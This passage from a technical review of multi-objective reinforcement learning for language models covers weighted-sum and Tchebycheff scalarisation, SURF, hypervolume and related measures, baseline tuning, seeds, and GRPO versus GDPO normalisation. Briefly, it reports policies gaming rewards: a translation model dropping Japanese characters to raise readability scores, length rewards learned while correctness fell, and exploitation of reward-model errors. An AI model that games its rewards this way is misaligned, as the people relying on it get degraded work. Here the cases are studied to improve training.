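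Experiments with dynamic reward weighting, which adjusts the training signal during training, do not show whether the front is convex or dented either. In one comparison on mathematics problems, Lu and colleagues' method was more accurate than fixed weights (0.850 against 0.832) and produced shorter, clearer solutions. A fixed-weight run that scores lower on every reward, as in He and Maghsudi's comparison, has not reached the front. The result is therefore evidence of better optimisation and is consistent with either shape.

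### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses. A network with 125 million parameters cannot represent every distribution, and it may not be able to represent the mixture of two policies that it can represent individually, so its trade-off curve could have dents. Picking one of the two trained policies at random for each request restores the missing outcomes, but requires storing both models. To show that a dent exists, a researcher would need to find a policy that no other run dominates but that lies below the straight line between two others by more than the variation between seeds.

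*On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2021) includes a toy experiment with such a dent, but only in the rewards of individual actions. The agent chooses a single number, and a standard test function turns it into two rewards. On a function with a dented front, weighted sums found only the two ends whatever the weights, while the paper's own method, DiME, found points all along it. But an agent that randomised between the two ends would have higher average rewards than DiME's points in the middle. The paper's penalty also differs from the usual one for language models, because it compares each update with the current policy and not with a fixed reference model. It limits the size of each step but not how far the policy moves overall, so the policy can still settle on one action.

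Deterministic policies are a more serious exception. A language model becomes deterministic under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so each prompt has only one response. Qiu and colleagues show that weighted sums may then miss Pareto-optimal policies. The gaps should be small over a large collection of prompts, since a deterministic policy can still write long reviews for some prompts and positive ones for others. They matter more when each prompt counts separately. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where choosing at random may be unethical.

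Even where the best policy for a weighted sum is the right one, training may not find it. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, trained a very small policy to assemble a program that prints "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. They checked each program on 60 inputs. One reward was the share of checks passed, which is a weighted sum with equal weights, and a perfect program maximises it. With this reward, and with 3 and 11 as the two numbers, only one of five runs reached a 90 per cent chance of writing a perfect program within 512,000 attempts. Partway through, the policies passed 98 per cent of the checks on average, but had a 0.03 per cent chance of passing the check for 33, the first multiple of both numbers. When only perfect programs were rewarded,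 no run reached the target. Yamashita and colleagues' method learns only from pairs in which one program passes every check the other passes and at least one more. All five of its runs reached the target, after about 100,000 attempts.

The last exception arises when the user wants both qualities in the same review. In the four-review example, suppose one policy writes short positive reviews half the time and long negative reviews the other half, while a second policy alternates between long positive and short negative reviews. Both policies average 0.5 on each reward, so any weighted sum of the two rewards is the same for both. But the second policy writes a review that is both long and positive half the time, and the first never does. Bao and colleagues raise a related objection about safety, that a high score on one reward can hide a serious violation on another.

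For goals like these, a designer can add a reward for the combination, such as the product of the sentiment and length rewards. The theorem then applies to the new set of rewards. Other goals depend on the averages, such as making the lowest average reward as high as possible. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies fairness goals of this type and shows that random policies can reach outcomes that deterministic ones cannot. The best outcome for such a goal still lies on the front, so some weights lead to it, but the designer does not know in advance which ones.

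### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Tchebycheff scalarisation is the usual alternative for reaching dents in a front. It starts from an ideal point z, whose coordinates are the best averages attainable on each reward alone (in practice, slightly more). It then picks the policy that minimises

max over i of w_i · (z_i − E[r_i]),

the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal. In the three-action example the ideal is (3, 3). With equal weights, the actions (3, 0) and (0, 3) each have a largest shortfall of 1.5, and (1, 1) has one of only 1, so a deterministic agent would choose the compromise. An agent that can randomise would still prefer the coin flip, with a shortfall of 0.75.

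For stochastic policies, the main advantage of Tchebycheff scalarisation over weighted sums is control over which trade-off is selected. Qiu and colleagues consider a straight front between (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Equal weights give every point on it the same weighted sum, 0.5, and any other weights select one of the ends, so weighted sums can reach the points in between but can't single one out. Tchebycheff scalarisation selects (0.5, 0.5) with equal weights and (0.65, 0.35) with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A KL penalty also gives weighted sums some of this control, because it leaves only one best policy for each choice of weights.

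Tchebycheff scalarisation can return policies that are only weakly Pareto-optimal, and it requires an ideal point that is unknown before training. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for allocation problems, estimated the ideal point during training. With that estimate, a smoothed version of the method gave the most robust results on strongly non-convex fronts. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), the unsmoothed version did better than weighted sums in one experiment and worse in another.

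It also fits poorly with PPO. The maximum depends on average rewards, and only the reward that lags furthest behind affects it, so the training signal can jump from one reward to another. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that putting a smooth maximum over the rewards into PPO's loss failed because the combined quantity was no longer a valid advantage. Qiu and colleagues avoid the jumps by alternating between raising the weights of lagging rewards and improving the policy for the current weights.

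These methods are not useful if the rewards barely compete. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which uses Tchebycheff scalarisation to improve the software around AI agents, notes that the method's ability to reach dents in the trade-off curve matters only when objectives trade off. In one of its tests, a single candidate was best on both objectives.

### Choosing weights for evenly spaced outcomes

Researchers usually map a trade-off curve by training policies at evenly spaced weights, such as 0, 0.1 and 0.2, but the outcomes tend to cluster. The table shows this for the length and brevity rewards, with β at 0.1 and the same reference model as before.

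| Weight on length | Long reviews |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% |
| 0.4 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.0% |
| 0.6 | 76.0% |
| 0.7 | 95.9% |
| 0.8 | 99.4% |

Raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 covers about 70 per cent of the curve, while raising it from 0 to 0.3 covers less than 1 per cent. If eleven runs used evenly spaced weights, most would produce nearly the same policy as a neighbouring run. Weights of about 0.487, 0.542 and 0.597 would give 25, 50 and 75 per cent long reviews.

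Jiang and colleagues derive how fast the outcome moves as the weight w on the first of two rewards changes. For a single prompt, the speed is

v(w) = (1/β) · √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂),

where the variance is over the policy's own responses, and each objective includes the KL cost. The variance is large while the policy still divides its probability between responses that favour one reward and responses that favour the other. Once it writes almost only one kind, the variance is close to zero and further changes in the weight do little. In the example, the variance is 0.84 with 30 per cent long reviews and 0.03 with 0.8 per cent. A smaller β tends to make the jump in the middle sharper.

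SURF (Sampling Uniformly along the Pareto Front) adjusts the reward weights to spread the outcomes evenly along the trade-off curve. It begins with evenly spaced weights and trains a policy briefly at each. It then adds up the distances between neighbouring outcomes to estimate how far along the curve each weight lies. Inverting this estimate gives new weights that should divide the curve into equal parts. Because short training runs give noisy outcomes, SURF moves the weights only part of the way to these new values each time, then continues training the existing policies. It works with PPO or any other training method that can handle a weighted sum of rewards.

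Jiang and colleagues tested SURF by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with PPO to summarise Reddit posts, with rewards for summary quality and faithfulness to the post. They compared it with evenly spaced weights, using the same amount of training per policy. SURF reduced the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring outcomes, divided by the mean gap, from 0.65 to 0.30. It also raised hypervolume, which here measures the area between the outcomes and a chosen reference point, from 3.76 to 4.03. The variation they report (about 0.3 for hypervolume) comes from ten batches of 64 test prompts, so it does not show how much the results would vary between training runs. The improvement in spacing is large, but the gain in hypervolume could be partly due to chance.

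SURF's guarantees cover two rewards and assume that changing the weights always changes the outcome. That assumption failed in Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiment, where all preference vectors produced nearly identical responses. If the two scorers in the SURF experiment are as close to independent as Lee and colleagues' scorers were, the SURF trade-off curve may come largely from the KL penalty, as in the four-review example. A run with a smaller β might then improve quality and faithfulness together.

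## How trade-offs are measured and methods compared

Researchers can compare two policies reward by reward. But many methods produce a set of policies, or one policy that responds to a preference vector, so researchers have to compare sets of outcomes. The usual measures summarise these sets in different ways and can rank different methods first.

### Plotted fronts and hypervolume

With two rewards, researchers can plot one reward on each axis and one point per preference vector. The plot shows how high the rewards go, where the gaps are and where one method dominates another. It is hard to read with three or more rewards, and when two fronts cross, it doesn't show which method is better overall. Researchers often remove dominated points before plotting. If results vary by chance, this keeps the runs that scored high by chance, so a method with more runs tends to look better.

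Hypervolume turns the plot into one number. With two rewards, it is the area of the region that a method's outcomes dominate, cut off at a chosen reference point. Suppose method A has the three trained policies from the four-review example, with sentiment and length scores of (0.83, 0.26), (0.62, 0.51) and (0.36, 0.76). Method B, invented for comparison, has a single policy at (0.70, 0.65). With the reference point at (0, 0), A's region divides into three vertical strips:

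A: 0.36 × 0.76 + 0.26 × 0.51 + 0.21 × 0.26 ≈ 0.461

B: 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455

A is slightly ahead. Moving the reference point to (0.30, 0.25) gives

A: 0.06 × 0.51 + 0.26 × 0.26 + 0.21 × 0.01 ≈ 0.100

B: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.160

and B is well ahead. A's extreme policies have lost most of their value. The one at (0.83, 0.26), for example, has a length score barely above the new cut-off of 0.25, so it adds almost nothing.

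Lee and colleagues set the reference point for each reward at the lowest score of any method at any preference vector, minus a tenth of the range. Adding a very poor method to the comparison therefore moves the reference point for all the others and can change their ranking. Hypervolumes from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same rewards and the same reference point.

The number of points also affects hypervolume, because an extra point can raise it but never lower it. In the example, A has three policies and B has one. The calculation also ignores outcomes that A could reach by choosing at random between neighbouring policies. Including them would raise A's area to about 0.52 when measured from the first reference point and about 0.16 when measured from the second, where it would equal B's.

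### Measures that use the preference vector

Hypervolume does not depend on which weights produced which outcome. If a system gave its longest reviews to users who asked for positive ones, and its most positive reviews to users who asked for long ones, its hypervolume would not change. He et al. therefore also check controllability, meaning whether outcomes follow the stated preference.

Lee and colleagues use three measures that take the preference into account. For each preference vector w on a test grid, they compute the scalarised return

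s_w = w₁J₁ + … + w_N J_N,

where J₁ to J_N are the average rewards when the method is given w. The inner product is the average of s_w over the grid. The minimum scalarised return is the lowest s_w, which belongs to the worst-served preference. The preference gap is the highest s_w minus the lowest, so a smaller gap is better. The table applies all of these to A and B, with weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1).

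| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | **0.461** | 0.455 |
| Hypervolume from (0.30, 0.25) | 0.100 | **0.160** |
| Inner product | **0.718** | 0.675 |
| Minimum scalarised return | 0.565 | **0.650** |
| Preference gap | 0.265 | **0.050** |

B has the smaller gap because it ignores the preference and always uses the same policy. Lee and colleagues warn about this and interpret the gap only together with the minimum return and the front. The inner product can be high even when a preference is badly served, because a high return elsewhere compensates.

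The minimum return depends on where the zero point of each reward scale is set. Adding 1 to every sentiment score does not change which policies are best, but it raises the minimum to 0.76 for A and leaves B's at 0.65, which reverses their order. The measure also does not account for how high a return was possible at each preference, so a low minimum may come from a preference that no policy could serve well.

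Such disagreements occur in real results. The table below gives Lee and colleagues' scores for summary quality and faithfulness, averaged over five seeds. Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups merge the parameters of separately trained models, while Rewards-in-Context puts target reward values in the prompt.

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Minimum return | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
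| MAESTRO | **1.478** | 0.604 | −0.282 | 2.153 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | **−0.184** | 2.256 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | **1.324** |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.958 |
| Panacea | 0.790 | **0.670** | −0.618 | 3.139 |

A different method does best on each measure. Panacea has the best inner product but the lowest hypervolume and the worst minimum return. Its best-served preference has a return of about 2.5, which raises the average. MAESTRO leads in hypervolume by 0.008, far less than its standard deviation of 0.111. On the two reward pairs for assistant dialogues, by contrast, MAESTRO is best on all four measures.

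### Distance from the reference model

None of these measures includes the KL divergence from the reference model. In the four-review example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 raised both scores of the equally weighted policy, but also raised its divergence from 0.22 to 0.80. If a paper presented the two policies as different methods and reported only their rewards, the second would appear to dominate, although they differ only in the strength of the KL penalty.

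Lee and colleagues point out that even when every method uses the same β, the KL penalty can be effectively stronger for a single model that serves every preference than for models trained on one reward each. When they divided β by the number of rewards, MAESTRO's front improved. But they also multiplied the target KL by the number of rewards, and they acknowledge that this may account for part of the gain.

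Researchers have to measure the divergence of the finished policies at every preference vector. A method has a clear advantage if its rewards are higher at an equal or lower divergence. If its divergence is higher too, researchers can train policies with both methods at several values of β and compare those with similar divergences.

### Tuned weighted sums in multi-task learning

A new method can also look good because the researcher put little effort into the baseline. The best evidence for this comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several prediction tasks, usually by minimising a sum of the task losses. Researchers have proposed many optimisers to replace the plain sum, such as MGDA, which looks for an update that lowers every loss at once, and PCGrad, which removes the part of each task's gradient that conflicts with another's.

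Kurin, De Palma and colleagues compared such optimisers with an unweighted sum on three image benchmarks and on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022). They used standard regularisation with the sum, such as dropout and weight penalties, and tuned the strength of the weight penalty for the other optimisers too. No optimiser consistently beat the sum. On CelebA, where the network predicts 40 attributes of a face, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the sum per pass through the data. On 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

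Earlier papers reported that PCGrad outperformed the baseline on Meta-World. Kurin and colleagues stabilised the baseline with a larger replay buffer, regularisation and different reward normalisation, and it then matched PCGrad. They suggest that the specialised optimisers help mainly by reducing overfitting. Their evidence for equal performance is mostly that the confidence intervals overlap, which is weak evidence on CelebA because they ran each method only three times.

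Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared specialised multi-task methods with weighted sums whose weights they tuned. They used translation models with about 120 million parameters, a size they chose to make the tasks compete. For each pair of languages, they trained 54 weighted-sum models, combining nine weightings with six learning rates. For English to French and Chinese, MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods all fell on the same trade-off front as the weighted sums. For French and Romanian, which had far less data, weighted sums with weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 were best on both languages. The specialised methods ended up near equal weights and did worse on test data.

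Computing a separate gradient for each task slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. When Xin and colleagues used the same computing time to train a model four times as deep with a weighted sum, the whole front improved.

The comparison gave the weighted sum 54 runs but most of the specialised methods only six, one for each learning rate. A method that finds a good compromise in six runs could still save a lot of work, and Xin and colleagues concede that their grid search takes too much compute for many uses. They also leave open whether their findings extend to reinforcement learning.

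Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) replied with a theoretical objection in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. They proved that when a linear network's shared layer is too narrow to fit every task, weighted sums generally miss part of the Pareto front. They then trained a network with a shared layer of width one to predict three robot-arm torques. The solutions from 100,000 random weightings clustered around those that favoured one or two tasks, while MGDA found a balanced solution that none of the weightings reached.

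Hu and colleagues say they do not aim to refute Xin and colleagues' experiments. Their proofs cover only the narrowest shared layer and one that is one unit too narrow. With two tasks, their condition for weighted sums to reach the whole front always holds, so weighted sums can miss part of the front only when there are three or more tasks. They also show that choosing at random between trained networks removes this problem, for the same reason that mixing policies makes a reward front convex. Their results are a reason to include other methods when a small model has many objectives, but the baseline still needs tuning.

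### Baselines for language models

Language-model researchers often give the weighted sum less attention than Xin and colleagues did. *STAGE* (2026) describes a method that controls when each of 15 criteria enters training. Its weighted-sum baseline gives every criterion a fixed weight of 1/15. The comparison is fair in that both use the same 20,000 queries and 600 PPO steps, but equal weights are only one of many possible choices, so an advantage over this baseline could come from better weights as well as from a better schedule.

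Lee and colleagues used a stronger baseline, training a separate weighted-sum policy for each of 11 preference vectors. These runs took 102 GPU hours in total, compared with 9 for MAESTRO, and MAESTRO matched or exceeded their results. This is good evidence that MAESTRO saves computation, but weaker evidence that one shared model has a better front, because a policy trained for a single preference should do at least as well if the training works and the divergence is the same. MAESTRO also had a better front than Bone Soups at each of three learning rates, but Lee and colleagues did not include the weighted sum in that comparison.

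Some apparent alternatives to weighted sums are themselves weighted sums. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* points out that the usual way of enforcing a constraint amounts to a weighted sum whose weights change during training. Xin and colleagues recorded the weights set by several specialised methods, and in most runs the weights barely changed. A useful control would therefore be to train a model on an ordinary weighted sum, using a new method's average weights. If the results are the same, the method's contribution is finding good weights, and changing them during training adds nothing.

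A full equivalent of Xin and colleagues' study for language models would vary the weights, learning rate and β for every method. No one appears to have run such a study.

### Seeds and multiple comparisons

Repeated training runs show how much a method's results vary by chance. With three runs, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average. The interval narrows to 1.2 standard deviations with five runs and 0.7 with ten. If two methods have five runs each, their true averages must differ by about two standard deviations for an ordinary t-test to detect the difference four times out of five.

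Repeated runs have to repeat the training, not just the text generation. In a film-review test of new DPO-style losses, Lu and colleagues averaged over ten rounds of text generation with different seeds. This reduces the noise from sampling text, but it does not show whether a second training run would give the same result.

Variation between seeds does not capture the effect of tuning either. Xin and colleagues simulated researchers who each try three learning rates a factor of ten apart but start from different values. The best result varied six to seven times as much between these researchers as between seeds at a fixed learning rate. An estimate from five seeds can therefore be precise but still reflect poor tuning.

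The risk of a chance finding grows with the number of comparisons. If a researcher tests 20 DPO variants against plain DPO at the 5 per cent level, and none truly differs from it, the chance of at least one significant result is about 64 per cent if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with four baselines on four measures and three pairs of rewards. That makes 48 comparisons, so the corrected threshold would be about 0.1 per cent. MAESTRO's largest leads would easily meet it. On harmlessness and helpfulness, for example, its hypervolume was 10.59, against 9.48 for Bone Soups, with standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.11.

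Choosing the best of many candidates has a similar effect. Lu and colleagues ranked their 100 or so candidate losses on MT-Bench, a dialogue benchmark that GPT-4 scores out of ten. The best loss scored 7.98, their own DPO model 7.89, and a DPO model released by Hugging Face 7.81. The gap between the two DPO models was almost as large as the gap between the best loss and Lu and colleagues' DPO model. On AlpacaEval, a separate benchmark, the same loss did slightly worse than DPO, beating GPT-4 in 10.7 per cent of comparisons against DPO's 11.2 per cent. Another loss from the search reached 14.1 per cent.

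### Training curves and test scores

A training curve shows the average reward of the responses used to update the policy. It helps reveal instability and compare training speed, but it can overstate how well the policy will do on new prompts. Taking the highest point on the curve adds bias, because the peak is partly luck. The usual solution is to choose settings and checkpoints on validation prompts, then score the chosen policy once on test prompts.

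CelebA shows how much this can matter. The table gives Xin and colleagues' average error rates.

| Method | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 8.73% | 9.23% |
| PCGrad | 8.89% | 9.35% |
| MGDA | 9.24% | 9.53% |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but the weighted sum's error rises by 0.50 points between validation and test, more than the 0.30 points that separate the methods on the test set. Comparing one's own validation score with someone else's test score could therefore show an improvement where there was none. Published errors for the weighted sum on this benchmark range from 8.71 to 9.99 per cent.

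Language-model studies need separate data for training, tuning and final evaluation. Lee and colleagues tuned Panacea's learning rate on validation prompts that were kept out of the final evaluation. They also left out one step of Bone Soups, because its released code tunes that step on validation data that overlap with the training data. The test set also has to be large enough, since with 100 prompts a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Testing on new prompts cannot show whether a policy has exploited errors in a reward model, so some researchers re-score the responses with a reward model that was not used in training.

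Results should include failed runs too. Lu and colleagues' plots for their film-review experiment include only models that converged. They report separately that their chosen loss worked poorly when β was 0.01 or lower, or 2.5 or higher. At 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews. The plots alone don't show that the method works over a limited range of β.

### What a small study should report

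A small study with several rewards should report at least the following:

- the average of each reward on test prompts, for every preference vector, with the KL divergence beside it and its unit stated;
- the plotted front, including dominated points, and the reference point and number of policies behind any hypervolume;
- a measure that uses the preference vector, if the method is meant to follow one;
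- a weighted sum with tuned weights and learning rate, and the number of tuning runs each method received;
- results from training on each reward alone;
- at least five training seeds per setting, with the spread between them and any failed runs;
- the number of methods, measures and settings tried, and any correction for multiple comparisons;
- the rule for choosing checkpoints, and the data it used.

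This is feasible for GPT-2 and film reviews. Comparing one new method with a weighted sum at five preference vectors, two values of β and five seeds takes 100 runs, which include the single-reward runs if (1, 0) and (0, 1) are among the vectors. Trying six learning rates for each method beforehand, at equal weights and one β, adds 12 runs. At two hours per run, the whole study would take a little over nine days on one graphics card.

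## Reward scale, normalisation and easy rewards

Two rewards with equal weights can still influence training unequally. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a reward affects training only to the extent that it varies between those responses. A reward that ranges from −5 to 5 can therefore dominate one that ranges from 0 to 1.

### How the more variable reward dominates

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived the correlation between each reward and GRPO's advantage. For two rewards with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and covariance c, the first reward's correlation in a very large group is

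(σ₁² + c) / (σ₁σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the sum. They simulated two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The formula gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so the advantage mostly reflects the second reward. The problem is worse when the rewards conflict. If the correlation between these two were −0.5, the first reward's correlation with the advantage would be −0.33, and training would tend to lower it.

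In the same paper, Ichihara and colleagues report a case of this in translation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The readability score penalises difficult Japanese words, and the model eventually stopped using Japanese characters. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in only 35.6 per cent of cases.

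Ichihara and colleagues' remedy, MO-GRPO, divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group before adding the rewards together. With this change, both scores rose slightly, to 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy, and the judge preferred the new translations in 68.8 per cent of cases.

Another test compared GRPO and MO-GRPO on a simple choice among 50 options with three rewards. The average of each reward rose with the same hidden quality of the option, but the added noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation helps here because the reward that varies least is also the most accurate. In other tasks, a reward may vary little because the policy has already learned it, and the remaining variation is then mostly noise.

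### From GRPO to GDPO

Applied to the weighted reward r_w(y), GRPO's advantage is

A(y) = (r_w(y) − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a January paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, examined the smallest case, with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.71, which gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and the standard deviation both double, and the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses. The other common definition gives −1 and 1 in both cases.)

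Liu and colleagues argue that a response that earns both rewards should produce a stronger update than one that earns only one. GRPO pushes the policy in the right direction in both cases, but it loses the difference in strength between prompts. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, points out that dividing by σ is equivalent to weighting each group by 1/σ.

Their method, GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation), normalises each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, and then adds a step over the whole training batch:

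A_k(y) = (r_k(y) − μ_k) / σ_k for each reward k,

A(y) = w₁A₁(y) + … + w_N A_N(y),

Â(y) = (A(y) − mean of A over the batch) / (standard deviation of A over the batch + ε).

Here μ_k and σ_k are computed from the group, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The batch step keeps the advantages at a similar size regardless of the number of rewards. Without it, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

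The table shows the two-response example, with equal weights and before the batch step.

| Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO doesn't preserve every distinction between responses. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so that every total is 1. They write that GDPO would give these responses non-zero advantages. Each reward does produce non-zero advantages (0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first, and the same values with opposite signs for the second), but with equal weights they add up to zero for every response.

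### What separate normalisation costs

Within a group, GDPO's combined advantage is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights w_k/σ_k instead of w_k. The rate at which one reward trades off against another therefore depends on σ_k as well as the designer's weights, so it differs from prompt to prompt and shifts during training as the policy changes. Multiplying a reward by ten has no effect, which is convenient if its scale was arbitrary, but it also means a designer can't use scale to prioritise a reward.

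Suppose eight of 16 responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The standard deviation is 0.5. If 15 of the 16 earn it, the standard deviation falls to 0.24, the reward's effective weight doubles, and the single failure gets an advantage of −3.9. This scaling can be useful on a hard problem, where a single correct answer among 16 attempts gets an advantage of +3.9 and may well deserve it.

With a reward that can take any value, separate normalisation may amplify noise. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, illustrate this with four responses and one reward that the policy has nearly maximised. A version with round numbers looks like this:

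| Response | Nearly maximised reward | Other reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.49 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.62 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.62 | −0.58 |

Only response 1 earns the second reward, and GRPO ranks it first by a wide margin. Normalising each reward separately turns differences of 0.05 in the first reward into advantages of ±1.41, which puts response 2 ahead of response 1. The constant ε does little to prevent this because it is much smaller than the standard deviation, which is 0.035 in this example.

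Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, prove that GRPO cannot distinguish between reward combinations with the same total, and they treat this loss of information as a flaw. It is a flaw if the weights were arbitrary, but if the designer chose them because one point of sentiment is worth one point of length, equal totals should get equal advantages.

### Tool calling

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model picks a software function and fills in its arguments. The format reward is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and gives partial credit for the right function, argument names and values. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four responses per prompt. The table shows results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public benchmark,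 averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without σ | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | Before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO does better on both measures at both model sizes, but its lead on format at 3 billion parameters is only 0.6 points, and the averages are reported without any measure of spread.

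In the third row, Liu and colleagues subtracted the group mean but did not divide by the standard deviation. In the two-response example, this also separates the cases to which GRPO gives the same advantages, with ±0.5 for totals of 0 and 1 and ±1 for totals of 0 and 2. Yet the policy never learned the format, so preserving more distinctions is not enough. A likely reason for the failure is that correctness can vary by 6 points and format by only 1. Dividing by σ gives format differences more influence in groups where correctness barely varies, and without the division they stay small in every group.

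The difference in range also complicates the comparison between GRPO and GDPO. Separate normalisation raises the relative influence of format, so a GRPO run with a larger format weight might have achieved some of the same gain. Liu and colleagues did not include such a run in this experiment.

### Mathematics with a token limit

The second task pairs two rewards with the same range, so scale matters less. A response earns 1 for a correct final answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on competition-level problems, with 16 responses per problem. The models were DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and 7B, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Each cell gives accuracy, with the percentage of responses over the limit in brackets.

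| Test | 1.5B GRPO | 1.5B GDPO | 4B GRPO | 4B GDPO | 7B GRPO | 7B GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 83.6 (1.5) | **86.2** (0.8) | 93.9 (0.8) | 93.9 (0.1) | **94.1** (0.5) | 93.9 (0.1) |
| AIME | 23.1 (10.8) | **29.4** (6.5) | 54.6 (2.5) | **56.9** (0.1) | 50.2 (2.1) | **53.1** (0.2) |
| AMC | 64.5 (3.2) | **69.0** (2.3) | **85.2** (0.7) | 84.3 (0.1) | 83.8 (0.6) | **84.0** (0.3) |
| Minerva | 43.5 (1.7) | **44.0** (0.3) | **52.4** (0.3) | 51.9 (0.1) | 53.2 (0.2) | **53.8** (0.1) |
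| Olympiad | 44.3 (2.6) | **46.6** (1.9) | 66.8 (1.6) | **67.5** (1.0) | **60.2** (1.1) | 59.7 (0.4) |

GDPO has fewer violations than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy is higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four, so Liu and colleagues' statement that it consistently outperforms GRPO is too strong. The average gain in accuracy over the five tests is 3.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.3 at 4 billion and 0.6 at 7 billion.

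The smaller differences may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues report no repeated training runs for this task, and they give the 7-billion-parameter model's Olympiad score as 59.7 per cent in one place and 59.3 in another. The largest gains are on the 2024 AIME competition, which has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

Neither method improved AIME accuracy over the original models, which wrote far longer answers. With GDPO, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 63.7 to 56.9 per cent, while the share of its responses over the length limit fell from 71.3 to 0.1 per cent.

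### Why the policy learns the easy reward first

With both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more under GDPO than under GRPO. After about 400 steps, the GRPO model's correctness began to fall again and its longest responses grew sharply.

A reward is easy if it provides a useful comparison in most groups. On AIME, the original 1.5-billion model exceeded the limit 91.5 per cent of the time. If the 16 responses in a group are independent, 76 per cent of groups will contain at least one shorter response to learn from. A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts will produce a correct answer in only 15 per cent of groups. Stopping sooner also works for every problem, whereas a correct answer needs different steps each time. A policy that stops sooner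 will sometimes stop before finishing a solution, which would explain the early fall in correctness.

How easy a reward is to learn depends on the starting model. When He and colleagues trained a model on tool calling with GRPO, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward stayed near zero until then. The correctness reward gives partial credit from the start, even though choosing the right function sounds harder than matching a format. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in Liu and colleagues' test initially produced the right format less than 5 per cent of the time, so most groups of four responses would contain no correctly formatted example.

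A modest cut to the easy reward's weight may not fix the problem. Liu and colleagues varied the length weight for the 7-billion-parameter model while keeping the correctness weight at 1. When they cut the length weight from 1 to 0.5, length violations on AIME rose only from 2.1 to 2.3 per cent with GRPO and from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent with GDPO. At a weight of 0.25, they rose to 4.9 per cent with GRPO and 3.9 per cent with GDPO.

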